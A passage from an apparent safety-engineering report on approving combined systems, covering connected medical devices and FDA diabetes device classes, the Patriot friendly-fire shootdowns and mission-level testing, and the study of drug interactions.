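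- Engineers know every path by which parts can affect each other, including shared hardware and the aircraft itself.
- The platform's usage domain includes every condition that matters, and the integrator checks both the individual applications and their combined demands against it.
- Suppliers state how their parts behave after a failure as well as in normal operation.
- The applicant knows exactly which parts and versions are on the aircraft, and can keep an unapproved combination from flying.
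- A reused part is unchanged, runs on the same hardware and does the same job. Otherwise, engineers analyze the differences and repeat the affected work.
- Suppliers give the integrator and applicant the information they need, and the applicant accepts responsibility for the whole aircraft.
- An authority can withdraw its acceptance and order corrections on every aircraft that contains the part.

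## Interoperable medical devices: approving parts that users combine

An aircraft manufacturer chooses the parts of its aircraft and is responsible for all of them, but hospital staff combine pumps, monitors and ventilators from different makers at the bedside and often have to coordinate them without any automatic help. Engineers and doctors have tried since the 2000s to connect such devices electronically. Regulators then have to approve each device without knowing which others users will connect to it.

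### A pump that could stop itself

After surgery, patients can often give themselves an opioid such as morphine by pressing a button on a computerized pump. Doctors introduced this method, called patient-controlled analgesia, in 1971. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* reports that patients who use it have less pain and are more satisfied than those who get opioids in other ways, but that harmful side effects remain a concern. Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it. The pump enforces a minimum time between doses, called the lockout interval, but an ordinary pump has no information about the patient's breathing.

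A bedside monitor may use a finger clip to measure oxygen saturation, which falls when a patient breathes too little. If the monitor isn't connected to the pump, it can only sound an alarm, and the pump will keep giving doses on request until someone arrives.

One solution is to build both functions into a single product. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes a pump that gives 1 milligram of morphine per request and pauses if oxygen saturation or pulse rate crosses a safety threshold. After a pause, it makes the patient wait longer between doses. One company designed both the pump and its algorithm, so it could study the whole loop. But a hospital would have to buy that pump, and every other combination of devices would need its own special product.

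In *Rationale and Architecture Principles for Medical Application Platforms*, Hatcliff, King and colleagues (2012) proposed a more general approach, the medical application platform, which is a computer system that connects devices from different makers and runs apps to coordinate them. They describe accidents that a very simple app could have prevented. In one, an anesthesiologist switched off a ventilator to keep the patient's lungs still for an X-ray. Then someone dropped the film, the operating table jammed, and the anesthesiologist forgot to turn the ventilator back on, and the patient died. An app could pause the ventilator, take the picture and restart the ventilator within seconds.

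### How the loop could fail

Connecting the devices also creates new hazards. With an app between the opioid pump and the monitor, the loop works like this:

1. The monitor measures the patient's oxygen saturation and breathing rate.
2. It sends the readings over a network to the app.
3. The app compares them with safety limits.
4. If a reading is too low, the app orders the pump to stop.
5. The patient's breathing recovers, and the next readings show this.

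If the network loses the stop command, the pump keeps running. A designer can instead make the pump give doses only while it has a recent permission from the app. Suppose each permission lasts two minutes and the app renews it every 30 seconds. The pump then stops only if four renewals in a row are lost. If the network loses one message in a hundred at random, the chance of losing any given four in a row is one in 100 million. But wireless faults can last for minutes, so patients would sometimes lose pain relief for no medical reason.

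A stale reading is harder to notice because a frozen monitor can keep sending its last normal value on time. With a lockout interval of five minutes, the patient could receive six more doses in half an hour. A very drowsy patient will usually stop pressing the button, but a visitor might press it for them. Time stamps help only if they record when the monitor took the reading, rather than when it sent the message, and the devices' clocks agree.

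When a finger clip slips off, the app stops getting readings. If the app treats a missing reading as a low one, it will stop the pump whenever the patient moves a hand, and staff may get tired of this and switch the app off. If it keeps using the last good reading, it will leave the patient unprotected. The monitor therefore has to report that the clip is off, and the app needs a rule for that case.

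Two apps can also control the same pump, so that one stops it because oxygen is low and another, which manages pain, starts it again. Hatcliff and colleagues suggest letting only one app control a device at a time, though several may read from it. That rule would not cover two apps that control separate pumps for the same patient, one delivering an opioid and the other a sedative. Both drugs can slow breathing, so the apps affect each other through the patient's body even though they never exchange a message. This is one of the hidden channels that Kopetz and colleagues warn about.

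### The integrated clinical environment

The best-known design for such a platform is the integrated clinical environment (ICE). The standards body ASTM International started work on it in 2006, building on a program led by the anesthesiologist Julian Goldman, and published it in 2009 as ASTM F2761. It covers equipment from different makers connected into one system for one seriously ill patient. ICE has four main elements:

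- The supervisor runs the apps and keeps them from disturbing each other, using the kind of partitioning found in avionics.
- The network controller keeps a list of the connected devices and carries their readings and commands.
- Each device has an interface through which it describes what it can measure and which commands it accepts.
- The data logger records what happened so that investigators can reconstruct it. The MD PnP Program's *ICE Standard* compares it to an aircraft's black box.

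The 2009 standard set out a general model but no detailed requirements, and Hatcliff and colleagues called their own account of its elements "informed speculation". The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) took over the standard in 2019 as AAMI 2700-1. AAMI's *Medical Devices and Medical Systems* (2019) kept the original text and still listed network control, device models, supervision and safe integration as subjects for future parts. AAMI's *Medical devices and medical systems* (2022) added requirements for the data logger.

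The Medical Device Coordination Framework, a research prototype that universities developed at the initiative of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), shows how the design might work at the bedside. A clinician picks an app from a library. The software looks for connected devices with the capabilities the app needs, checks each device's security certificate, and consults a list of devices that the hospital's engineers have approved. It also works out whether the network can deliver messages fast enough. If anything is missing, the app won't start. Otherwise, the software reserves the computing and network capacity the app needs, so an app that starts later can't take it.

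These checks depend on how much the interface descriptions contain. Hatcliff and colleagues complained that an existing standard, IEEE 11073, let a device describe its signals but not how long it takes to obey a command or when it changes mode by itself. For example, many pumps stop when they detect air in the line, and an app without that information could go on calculating doses for a patient who is getting none.

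Monitors can calculate even a simple reading differently. Suppose two monitors report breaths per minute, but one averages over the last 10 seconds and the other over the last 60. A patient's breathing suddenly drops from 12 breaths per minute to 4, and the app stops the pump when the reading falls to 8. The faster monitor will report 8 after 5 seconds and the slower one after 30. If the interface specifies only the unit, the app will treat the monitors as interchangeable.

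### What AAMI/UL 2800 and the FDA's guidance add

ICE describes the elements of a connected system but not how its makers and users should do their work. AAMI (2019) and the safety organization Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published a standard for this, AAMI/UL 2800-1, which covers the safety and security of connected medical systems during development, deployment, assembly and operation. Including assembly matters because a system that staff put together at the bedside doesn't exist until long after its makers have finished their tests. UL Standards & Engagement and AAMI have since replaced the first edition with a general standard and supplementary ones.

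In *Design Considerations and Pre-market Submission Recommendations for Interoperable Medical Devices* (2017), the FDA asked manufacturers to state what each electronic interface is for, who will use it and what its limits are, and to put the information users need in the labeling. It also asked them to cover delayed, corrupted and unsynchronized data in their risk analysis. The FDA's example of a bad connection is a device that sends a patient's weight in kilograms to one that expects pounds. The second device would then treat a 70-kilogram patient as weighing 70 pounds, or about 32 kilograms.

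The guidance also says that if a device will connect to only a few others, the maker may test it with each of them. If it will connect to many, the FDA suggests testing it against the interface specification and with representative devices. This is practical, but a representative device may perform better than the specification requires, and then the test won't show what happens with one that barely meets the specification.

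In its guidance, the FDA calls interoperability a shared risk among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and patients. It wants manufacturers to list the safety measures that others, such as the person who installs the system, must carry out. The guidance is not binding, and calling the risk shared does not establish who has to notice a problem. The FDA still listed the guidance as final in June 2026.

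### A hundred approvals or twenty

In 2012 the FDA reviewed medical systems only as a whole. Hatcliff and colleagues explain that the maker of a system with interchangeable devices needed approval for every possible combination, an approach they call pairwise regulation. They wanted component-wise regulation, where the regulator approves each device against a shared interface and users may combine approved devices without further review. This approach resembles the FAA's incremental acceptance, except that no integrator submits the finished assembly for approval.

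With ten monitors and ten pumps, pairwise regulation takes 10 × 10 = 100 approvals, while component-wise regulation takes 10 + 10 = 20, plus an initial review of the platform. An eleventh monitor needs ten more approvals under pairwise regulation and one more under component-wise regulation. With ten monitors, ten pumps and ten apps that each work with any monitor and any pump, the totals are 1,000 and 30, plus the platform review in the component-wise case.

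Reviewing each device separately, rather than every pair, is enough only if an app is safe with every monitor that meets the interface specification, including one that barely meets it. The specification must therefore cover everything about a monitor that matters to the patient's safety. Any omission affects all the combinations. If the specification left out the time over which a monitor averages its readings, all twenty devices could pass and some pairs would still react too slowly. A regulator who reviewed each pair might catch this.

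Hatcliff and colleagues knew they were asking for more than other industries had achieved. In avionics, they note, a prime contractor with expert knowledge assembles the system before anyone uses it. On their platform, a clinician with no engineering training might connect an app to a device that nobody had tested with it. They wanted components to interact only through declared interfaces, independent laboratories to certify compliance, and a series of trial submissions to show regulators that the reasoning was sound. They admitted that no existing framework met all these demands. Their group included Goldman and an FDA employee, so it had both influence over the outcome and a stake in it.

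### Separate classes for diabetes devices

Component-wise approval reached patients through diabetes care. People who need insulin can wear a sensor that measures glucose under the skin and a pump that delivers insulin. A program called a dosing controller reads the sensor and adjusts the pump. Too little insulin causes high blood sugar and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition. Too much causes low blood sugar, which can make a person lose consciousness.

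The FDA created a separate device class for each of the three parts:

| Part | First device | Date of classification |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose monitor | Dexcom G6 | March 27, 2018 |
| Insulin pump | Tandem t:slim X2 | February 14, 2019 |
| Dosing controller | Tandem Control-IQ | December 13, 2019 |

A new type of device normally falls into the FDA's strictest class. The agency put these three in the middle class, provided they meet special controls, which are requirements specific to a type of device. Makers of later devices can use a simpler procedure if they show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

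The controls for monitors set numerical limits on error. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires a clinical study that compares the monitor's readings with laboratory measurements of blood. For adults, these shares of the readings must be close to the laboratory value:

| Monitor reading (mg/dL) | Small error | Large error |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
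| 70 to 180 | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

The study has to show this with 95 percent confidence, so a small study needs a better result. If the readings were independent, proving that more than 70 percent fall within 15 percent would require roughly 78 percent of them to do so in a sample of 100, but only about 71 percent in a sample of 10,000. The monitor must also never show a value below 70 when the laboratory value is above 180, or the reverse. Its data must not have gaps long enough to prevent a connected device from doing its job.

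A controller's designer can work from these figures without knowing which monitor a patient will wear. The figures are an example of a contract, the engineering term for a statement of what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The designer also has to plan for the errors the contract permits. A monitor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day, so nearly three a day could be wrong by more than 40 percent.

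The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) requires evidence that the pump delivers doses accurately and detects blockages. The pump must authenticate any device that connects to it, report its battery level and remaining drug, and log every command. The FDA lists conflicting commands as a risk and asks for fail-safe features to deal with them.

A pump that loses contact with its controller must keep therapy safe, for instance by returning to a preprogrammed rate. The safe response for an opioid pump would usually be to stop, but stopping an insulin pump for long is dangerous, so a platform can't apply one rule to all pumps that lose their connection.

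The controller's maker has most of the duties that concern the whole system. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires the maker to supply clinical data on how the controller performs in use and to specify the performance required of connected monitors and pumps. The controller may take readings only from monitors in the FDA's class and command only pumps in the FDA's class, unless the agency accepts another type. The maker must also agree with the makers of the connected devices on who handles complaints, reports injuries and investigates. The labeling must list the compatible devices and the configurations they can be used in.

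That last requirement makes the arrangement more closed than the platform Hatcliff and colleagues had in mind. Patients choose from a list, and someone has checked the connection to every device on it. With ten monitors, ten pumps and five controllers, the FDA reviews 25 products instead of 500 combinations. The makers are spared less work, because they still have to validate each connection they put on the label.

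### What the FDA has cleared

Makers have used all three classes. The FDA cleared Tandem's Mobi pump in FDA (2023)|October 2023, Dexcom's G7 monitor in February 2024 and the Omnipod 5 dosing algorithm in December 2025.

In its letters on the two devices, the FDA classifies the Omnipod algorithm as a controller and the G7 as a monitor. Medtronic's SmartGuard controller runs inside a compatible pump and takes readings from a compatible monitor, according to a filing reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy.

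Some monitors don't fit the original class. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1357* describes a separate class for a sensor that stays under the skin for up to six months and contains a drug, dexamethasone. Under the 2022 text of the controller rules, the FDA has to accept such a monitor before a controller can use it. These clearances show that companies can use the procedure, but not how often the resulting combinations harm people.

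### The 2024 recall

Tandem's t:connect app lets people view their insulin pump's data and control some of the pump's functions from a phone. The FDA first cleared the app in February 2022, according to Popular Science's *FDA issues recall for diabetes app after over 200 reported injuries*. Tandem released version 2.7 for iPhones on February 12, 2024.

The new version sometimes crashed, and the phone's operating system automatically restarted it. FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* explains that this cycle repeated and caused excessive Bluetooth communication that drained the pump's battery. The pump could then shut down earlier than its user expected and stop delivering insulin. By April 15, 2024, the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries and no reports of deaths. It put the recall, which covered 85,863 copies of the app, in its most serious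 category.

That is about 2.6 reported injuries for every thousand copies. The true rate is uncertain, since some users may not have reported an injury and some reported injuries may have had another cause. Tandem later counted 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalizations, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

The app was faulty, so this was not a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense. But the hazard was emergent, because an app that crashes on an unconnected phone can't interrupt insulin delivery. Redmond would probably call it a resource hazard, since one part used up a resource that another part needed. Restarting a crashed app is normally helpful, and Apple's engineers had no particular reason to think about an insulin pump's battery.

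The FDA's controls for pumps come close to covering the case where another device drains a pump's battery by connecting too often. They require a pump to report its battery level and to keep working safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. The second requirement protects the battery only if the maker has specified how often another device may connect. A pump that loses communication is supposed to switch to a safe rate, but it can't do that with an empty battery.

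Tandem took about eight months to repair the fault. It told users in March to install version 2.7.1, but some pumps still lost power too quickly, so it released version 2.8.2 in August. In October it asked users to delete and reinstall the app. FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:connect mobile app* (2024) gives the cause as a change in software design. The recall was still open in June 2026.

Tandem made both the app and the pump, so the recall is weak evidence against approving different makers' products separately. If anything, it suggests that having a single maker is not enough to prevent such failures, since Tandem had access to both designs and still released an update that disabled the pump.

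### What made separate approval workable

Separate approval worked for diabetes devices partly because little has to pass between them, mainly glucose readings and insulin doses. Laboratories can measure glucose independently, so the FDA could set numerical limits on a monitor's error, and a controller's designer could plan for errors of that size. Setting such limits would be much harder for a part whose output has no agreed correct value.

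The controller's maker also takes on much of an integrator's work. It specifies the other devices, tests the connections, lists the permitted configurations and arranges in advance who will investigate an accident. Users still assemble the system, but from parts that someone has already considered together, and authentication helps keep other devices from connecting.

Each part must also remain safe when the others stop sending data or send bad data, and engineers have to define "safe" for each treatment. The interface has to cover shared resources such as battery power as well as message content. When a part changes, its maker has to test the new version with the devices it connects to, including a phone whose operating system another company controls.

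Finally, the FDA and the manufacturers could learn of injuries, consult logs to find the responsible part, and reach most of the people who used it. Tandem could contact its users by email, post and a message in the app. Those users still had to install the correction, and until they did, the app on their phones could cause an approved pump to run out of power.

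## Defense systems of systems: testing whole missions

Armed forces connect weapons, aircraft and command posts that different organizations bought for different purposes. In mission-level testing, engineers check whether these systems achieve an operational goal together, as well as whether each meets its own requirements. The US Army's Patriot missile batteries showed the need for such tests in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq.

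### The loss of a British Tornado

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In Iraq its job was to stop ballistic missiles, though it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, rated the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

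On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile as it descended toward its base in Kuwait. Both airmen died. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). Most of them fit into one sequence:

1. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio requests, had a fault. Its power supply had probably failed, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.
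2. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have.
3. The battery requested identification and got no reply. It could send encrypted requests, known as Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for the unencrypted Mode 1 that all coalition aircraft used.
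4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so they knew little about other air traffic.
5. The firing rules allowed self-defense, and the crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

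The airspace planners could have helped too, but they set the return route without considering the batteries' positions. There was a procedure for aircraft without working IFF, but the Tornado's crew didn't know they needed it.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)* reports a narrower explanation from US Central Command, which found that the IFF failure led to the misidentification and that the crew followed the existing rules. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shootdown, so this was not a component interaction accident in Leveson's sense. But an IFF system that fails to reply is dangerous only near someone who treats the missing reply as a sign of an enemy. The British explanation is more useful because equipment will sometimes fail, and the other factors determined what happened when it did.

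The Mode 1 factor may have mattered less than the board thought, because if the power failure disabled the Tornado's whole IFF system, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 request either.

### What people had tested beforehand

The Tornado's Mode 4 identification friend or foe (IFF) system passed a ground crew check before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it responded to any interrogation during the flight. The senior officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's IFF with a control authority after takeoff, which would test the aircraft together with the people who rely on its signal.

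*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown the Army that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, found that developers had assumed operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they could. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a proper fix.

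So different people knew about several of the weaknesses. The public accounts describe no test that combined a silent aircraft, an isolated battery and a crew with a minute to decide, though the board's full report is classified.

The ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles also made mistakes likely. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. If the computer mislabeled just one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. A test with ten missiles and two friendly aircraft would almost certainly not reveal these errors.

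In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley reports that an engineer at the main contractor told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode had been adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the air is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. As with Ariane 5's inertial unit, engineers reused a design where its original assumptions no longer held.

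### How a precaution led to the second loss

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone could check again before a missile was fired. The computer could stay in automatic mode because it could not fire until a launcher was ready.

Later in the campaign, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. Hawley describes how the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

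Redmond would call this an interoperability hazard, since "ready" had different meanings for the director and the computer. The order and the standby precaution were both sensible, but together they turned an instruction to prepare into an instruction to fire.

Investigators put more weight on the people involved. Ricks reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) that a military inquiry attributed the loss partly to operators at two Patriot batteries. An Army board also recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it thought he had enough information to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed and argued that the crews had acted as they were trained. He was not neutral, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but a reprimand would not have changed the effect of the order.

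### Why whole systems of systems are hard to test

The US missile defense system is an acknowledged system of systems, meaning that it has its own manager while its constituent systems keep theirs. According to the Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008), testing everything such a system can do may be very difficult or infeasible. Dahmann, Rebovich and colleagues explain why in more detail in *Systems of Systems Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2010). They also did much of the work on the guide, so the two sources aren't independent, but both draw on interviews with engineers who run such programs.

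Constituent systems change on separate schedules. If ten systems each release two new versions a year, something changes every 18 days on average, and a joint test that takes three months to prepare will be out of date before it starts. Managers could hold every release until all the systems are ready, but each system has other users waiting for its next version.

Nobody has authority over all the systems. The manager of the system of systems cannot force the owner of a constituent system to test it under particular conditions. Owners whose systems have passed their own tests are reluctant to wait for a joint test, and even more reluctant to stop a delivery because the joint test found a problem.

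It can also be unclear what to test. The missile defense system is meant to defend against ballistic missiles of all ranges in all phases of flight, a goal too broad to test directly. Engineers usually write detailed requirements only for the individual systems. In a presentation on testing, the NDIA, a US defense industry association, asked what to do if every system meets its specification but nobody can confirm that the whole has improved as expected.

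Even when everyone cooperates, a full test may cost too much, because testers must bring together all the systems, write scenarios and collect data from every participant. Dahmann and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the cost. Missile defense testers add joint events to tests that a constituent system has already scheduled. Other programs set regular delivery dates, perhaps every three months, and test whatever is ready, leaving late systems for the next date. This approach works less well for safety, where engineers may have to test large parts of the whole together before anyone uses any new piece.

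### Working through a mission thread

Testers make a broad goal manageable by choosing mission threads. A mission thread is the sequence of activities, across all the systems involved, that achieves one operational result. In a hypothetical thread based on the Tornado's loss, a friendly aircraft flies home past a Patriot battery while the enemy is firing ballistic missiles. Testers could measure each step:

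| Step | Measure |
|---|---|
| Planners send the return route and IFF codes to every battery | Share of batteries that have both before takeoff |
| The battery tracks the aircraft and requests identification | Share of friendly aircraft that answer correctly |
| The computer classifies the track | Share of friendly aircraft labeled as missiles |
| The crew asks headquarters about the track | Seconds until an answer arrives |
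| The crew decides whether to fire | Share of wrong labels the crew corrects in time |

Testers also need measures of effect, which concern the outcome of the whole mission. In this case, they are the share of friendly aircraft that get home and the share of enemy missiles that the battery intercepts. Both are necessary because a battery could avoid hitting friendly aircraft by never firing. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since there is often no time to get permission. He also thought it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

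The thread can fail even if every step meets its own requirement. Suppose the crew has 60 seconds. The computer takes 10 to classify the track, headquarters takes 35 to answer, and the crew takes 20 to weigh the answer. Each time may be acceptable by itself, but the total is 65 seconds.

The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to act according to the British board, but less than 10 seconds according to Hawley. If Hawley is right, headquarters could not have answered in time, and better communications would have helped only by showing the crew the friendly aircraft before the alarm.

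### Simulation and sampling

Testers rarely have enough real aircraft and batteries for a thread like this, so they combine three kinds of simulation. In live simulation, real people operate real equipment. In virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment. In constructive simulation, a computer simulates both. A single test could put a real Patriot crew at a real console, a pilot in a flight simulator and several hundred computer-generated aircraft on the radar screen.

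This is probably the only affordable way to give a crew realistic traffic, but testers find only the interactions that someone has modeled. If every simulated IFF failure set off a cockpit warning, testers would miss the Tornado's silent failure. A simulation without radar interference would not produce the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss. Ariane 5's engineers had the same problem when they replaced the real inertial units with software models.

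Dahmann and colleagues found that engineers on defense programs saw the potential of simulation but made limited use of it. The programs were short of skilled staff, data and money, and their simulation tools often weren't detailed or flexible enough.

Testers also have to choose which conditions to run. In the hypothetical thread, six conditions could each take two values:

- the aircraft's IFF works or is silent
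- the battery is connected or isolated
- the flight path looks ordinary or resembles a missile's
- the computer is in automatic or semi-automatic mode
- traffic is light or heavy
- the crew has or hasn't practiced with false alarms

Six conditions with two possible values each make 2⁶, or 64, different missions. In a designed experiment, testers select a sample that still shows how the conditions interact. Twelve well-chosen missions are enough to include every combination of values for any three conditions. But if an accident needs particular values of five conditions, twelve missions can include at most twelve of the 32 possible combinations.

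Running a combination of systems once may not reveal a failure, because crews and equipment don't behave identically every time. If testers see no wrongful shots in *n* independent flights, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Patriot wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. To show that a new version does better, testers would need about 60,000 flights without a wrongful shot, which is more than the coalition flew in the campaign. Testers can learn faster by deliberately creating difficult conditions, such as a silent IFF system, but then they need a separate estimate of how often those conditions occur.

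### Deciding when to test again

The NDIA, reporting on its members' 2011 work, recommended concentrating tests on risky changes. Engineers look at each planned change and ask which other systems it could affect. A sensor that produces better data in the same format and quantity may need no joint test, but one that sends more data deserves a joint test because it could overload a system downstream. Engineers can combine evidence from earlier tests, models and linked laboratories, and save live tests for the greatest risks.

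This seems a sensible use of a limited budget, but it depends on someone recognizing what counts as a change. The order to keep Patriot launchers on standby did not change any equipment or software, so a list of system upgrades would not have included it. The NDIA's members also left open how well the main parts of their approach had worked in practice.

Exercises and real operations provide evidence that testers could not afford to produce themselves. They also expose differences that laboratory tests may miss, such as crews using the same word or symbol differently. However, exercises happen when the forces are available, which may be months after the relevant change. Their results also help only if somebody acts on them, and Mode 4's record shows that a known fault can remain uncorrected for a long time.

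### Joint testing since 2003

The Army later tested a major software upgrade that was supposed to correct many of the problems from Iraq. Hawley, whose team evaluated the operators' performance, reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still far too frequent. The test exposed this continuing hazard, but the problems with operators and their training were mostly ignored in the request to release the upgrade.

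He also thought the crew's training had been too poor for a fair test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had criticized the military in 2000 for preparing test participants badly. Poor preparation can make a good system look bad or, if the crew has rehearsed the script, hide a bad system's faults. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in Patriot tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

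The problem extended beyond Patriot. *Operational Testing*, by Kometer, Burkhart and colleagues, examined the Air Force's need for a method of testing systems of systems and for the facilities to support it. The need arises partly because each service buys its own equipment and runs most of its own operational tests.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees those tests and reports to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The smaller office could still do good work on individual weapons, but it will have less time to examine how systems from different programs work together, which no program manager has much reason to do.

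Friendly fire still happens. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and nearly hit another, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The carrier's group was under attack and had already shot down two cruise missiles and two drones. As in the Tornado case, friendly aircraft were returning through the same airspace as enemy missiles, though the causes of the two shootdowns may differ.

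### What a passed mission test shows

A passed test is good evidence that these versions of the systems, with similar crews and conditions, can carry out that mission. It is much weaker evidence about another mission, even one that uses the same equipment. Patriot had apparently succeeded against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and Hawley thinks this encouraged the Army to trust its automatic mode. But intercepting Scuds showed little about whether Patriot would avoid firing on friendly aircraft. In 2003 it did this badly, although it did well at intercepting missiles.

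Testers can still reuse some evidence by comparing the two missions step by step. If a new mission uses the same radar against the same kind of target, the tracking results probably still apply. If the battery will be out of contact with headquarters, results from a connected battery no longer show how well the crew can correct a wrong label. But a small change in one step can affect the others, as the standby order did.

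For this reason the NDIA suggested giving users a description of capabilities and limitations after each round of tests, instead of a simple pass. This is close to a usage domain for the whole set of systems. A commander could then see, for example, that nobody had tested a battery without its communications equipment, and keep friendly aircraft away from it.

To test whole missions, testers need to know which missions matter and be able to measure success in them. They need crews who resemble the real ones, and either the constituent systems themselves or models that reproduce those systems' faults as well as their normal behavior. They also need to know which versions and procedures are in use and when either changes. Someone needs the authority to delay a system or restrict its use when a joint test goes badly, even if the system has passed all its own tests.

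## Drug interactions: finding harmful combinations after approval

Drug regulators have less control than military testers, who can choose which missions to test, because doctors and patients combine medicines in ways that nobody planned. A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect of another, and it can make two drugs dangerous together even if each is acceptably safe alone. To find these emergent hazards before approval, regulators have companies test how a new drug affects the body's main ways of removing drugs. After approval, they search reports of harm for combinations that appear more often than expected.

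### Why regulators approve drugs one at a time

Regulators usually decide whether a single drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular disease. They also review some combinations, such as pills that contain two drugs, but a thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, and nobody could run a trial of each. According to *SignalDetDDI*, a paper on software for detecting interactions, about 30 percent of elderly patients take six or more drugs at once, which means at least 15 pairs per patient.

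Clinical trials of a new drug reveal little about harmful combinations. They are typically too small to detect unexpected interactions, and they often exclude people who take certain other medicines (Hult, Sartori and colleagues, 2020, *A Feasibility Study of Drug–Drug Interaction Signal Detection in Regular Pharmacovigilance*). Suppose 1 percent of the 3,000 people in a trial also take an older drug, and the combination seriously harms one person in a hundred. Only 30 people take both, so there is a 74 percent chance that the combination will seriously harm none of them.

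### Terfenadine and ketoconazole

Terfenadine was a popular hay fever drug in the 1980s and 1990s. A liver enzyme called CYP3A4 normally converted nearly all of it into fexofenadine before it reached the rest of the body. Fexofenadine relieves hay fever without disturbing the heart, but terfenadine can upset the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. Ketoconazole, a treatment for fungal infections, blocks CYP3A4, so patients who took both drugs could build up dangerous amounts of unconverted terfenadine. Manufacturers withdrew terfenadine in the late 1990s, and people now take fexofenadine directly.

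The two drugs interfered because both acted on the same enzyme, CYP3A4, much as two avionics applications can interfere by competing for one processor. Knowing this, researchers could predict harmful interactions between terfenadine and any other strong CYP3A4 blocker without waiting for patients to take each combination.

### Testing the enzyme instead of the pair

ICH's *Drug Interaction Studies* (2024), also called M12, is a guideline on how companies should look for interactions of this kind. ICH is an international council where regulators and the drug industry agree on common requirements. M12 calls the affected drug (here, terfenadine) the object and the drug that affects it (ketoconazole) the precipitant. A company has to study its new drug in both roles.

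To learn how other drugs might affect the drug, researchers work out how the body eliminates it and which enzymes break it down. They usually start with the seven enzymes or enzyme groups most often involved. If one enzyme accounts for at least 25 percent of elimination, the company generally has to test the drug in people together with a strong inhibitor of that enzyme.

Simple arithmetic shows why the share matters. A person's total exposure to a drug is inversely proportional to how quickly the body clears it. If one enzyme does a fraction *f* of the clearing and an inhibitor blocks it completely, exposure rises by a factor of

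1 / (1 − *f*)

Exposure rises by a third when *f* is 0.25, an increase that patients can tolerate for many drugs. It rises tenfold when *f* is 0.9 and a hundredfold when *f* is 0.99, so an ordinary dose can act like a massive overdose.

For the drug as a precipitant, the basic procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers measure how strongly the drug inhibits each major enzyme in the laboratory. The result is an inhibition constant, *K*, which is lower for stronger inhibitors.
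2. They take the highest concentration the drug reaches in patients' blood, *C*, counting only the part that isn't bound to proteins. If *C*/*K* is below 0.02, they can normally rule out this kind of inhibition.
3. If the ratio is higher, they can use more detailed models of how the drug moves through the body.
4. If the models don't rule out a problem either, they run a clinical study. People take an index drug, whose dependence on the enzyme is well known, with and without the new drug, and researchers compare its levels in their blood.

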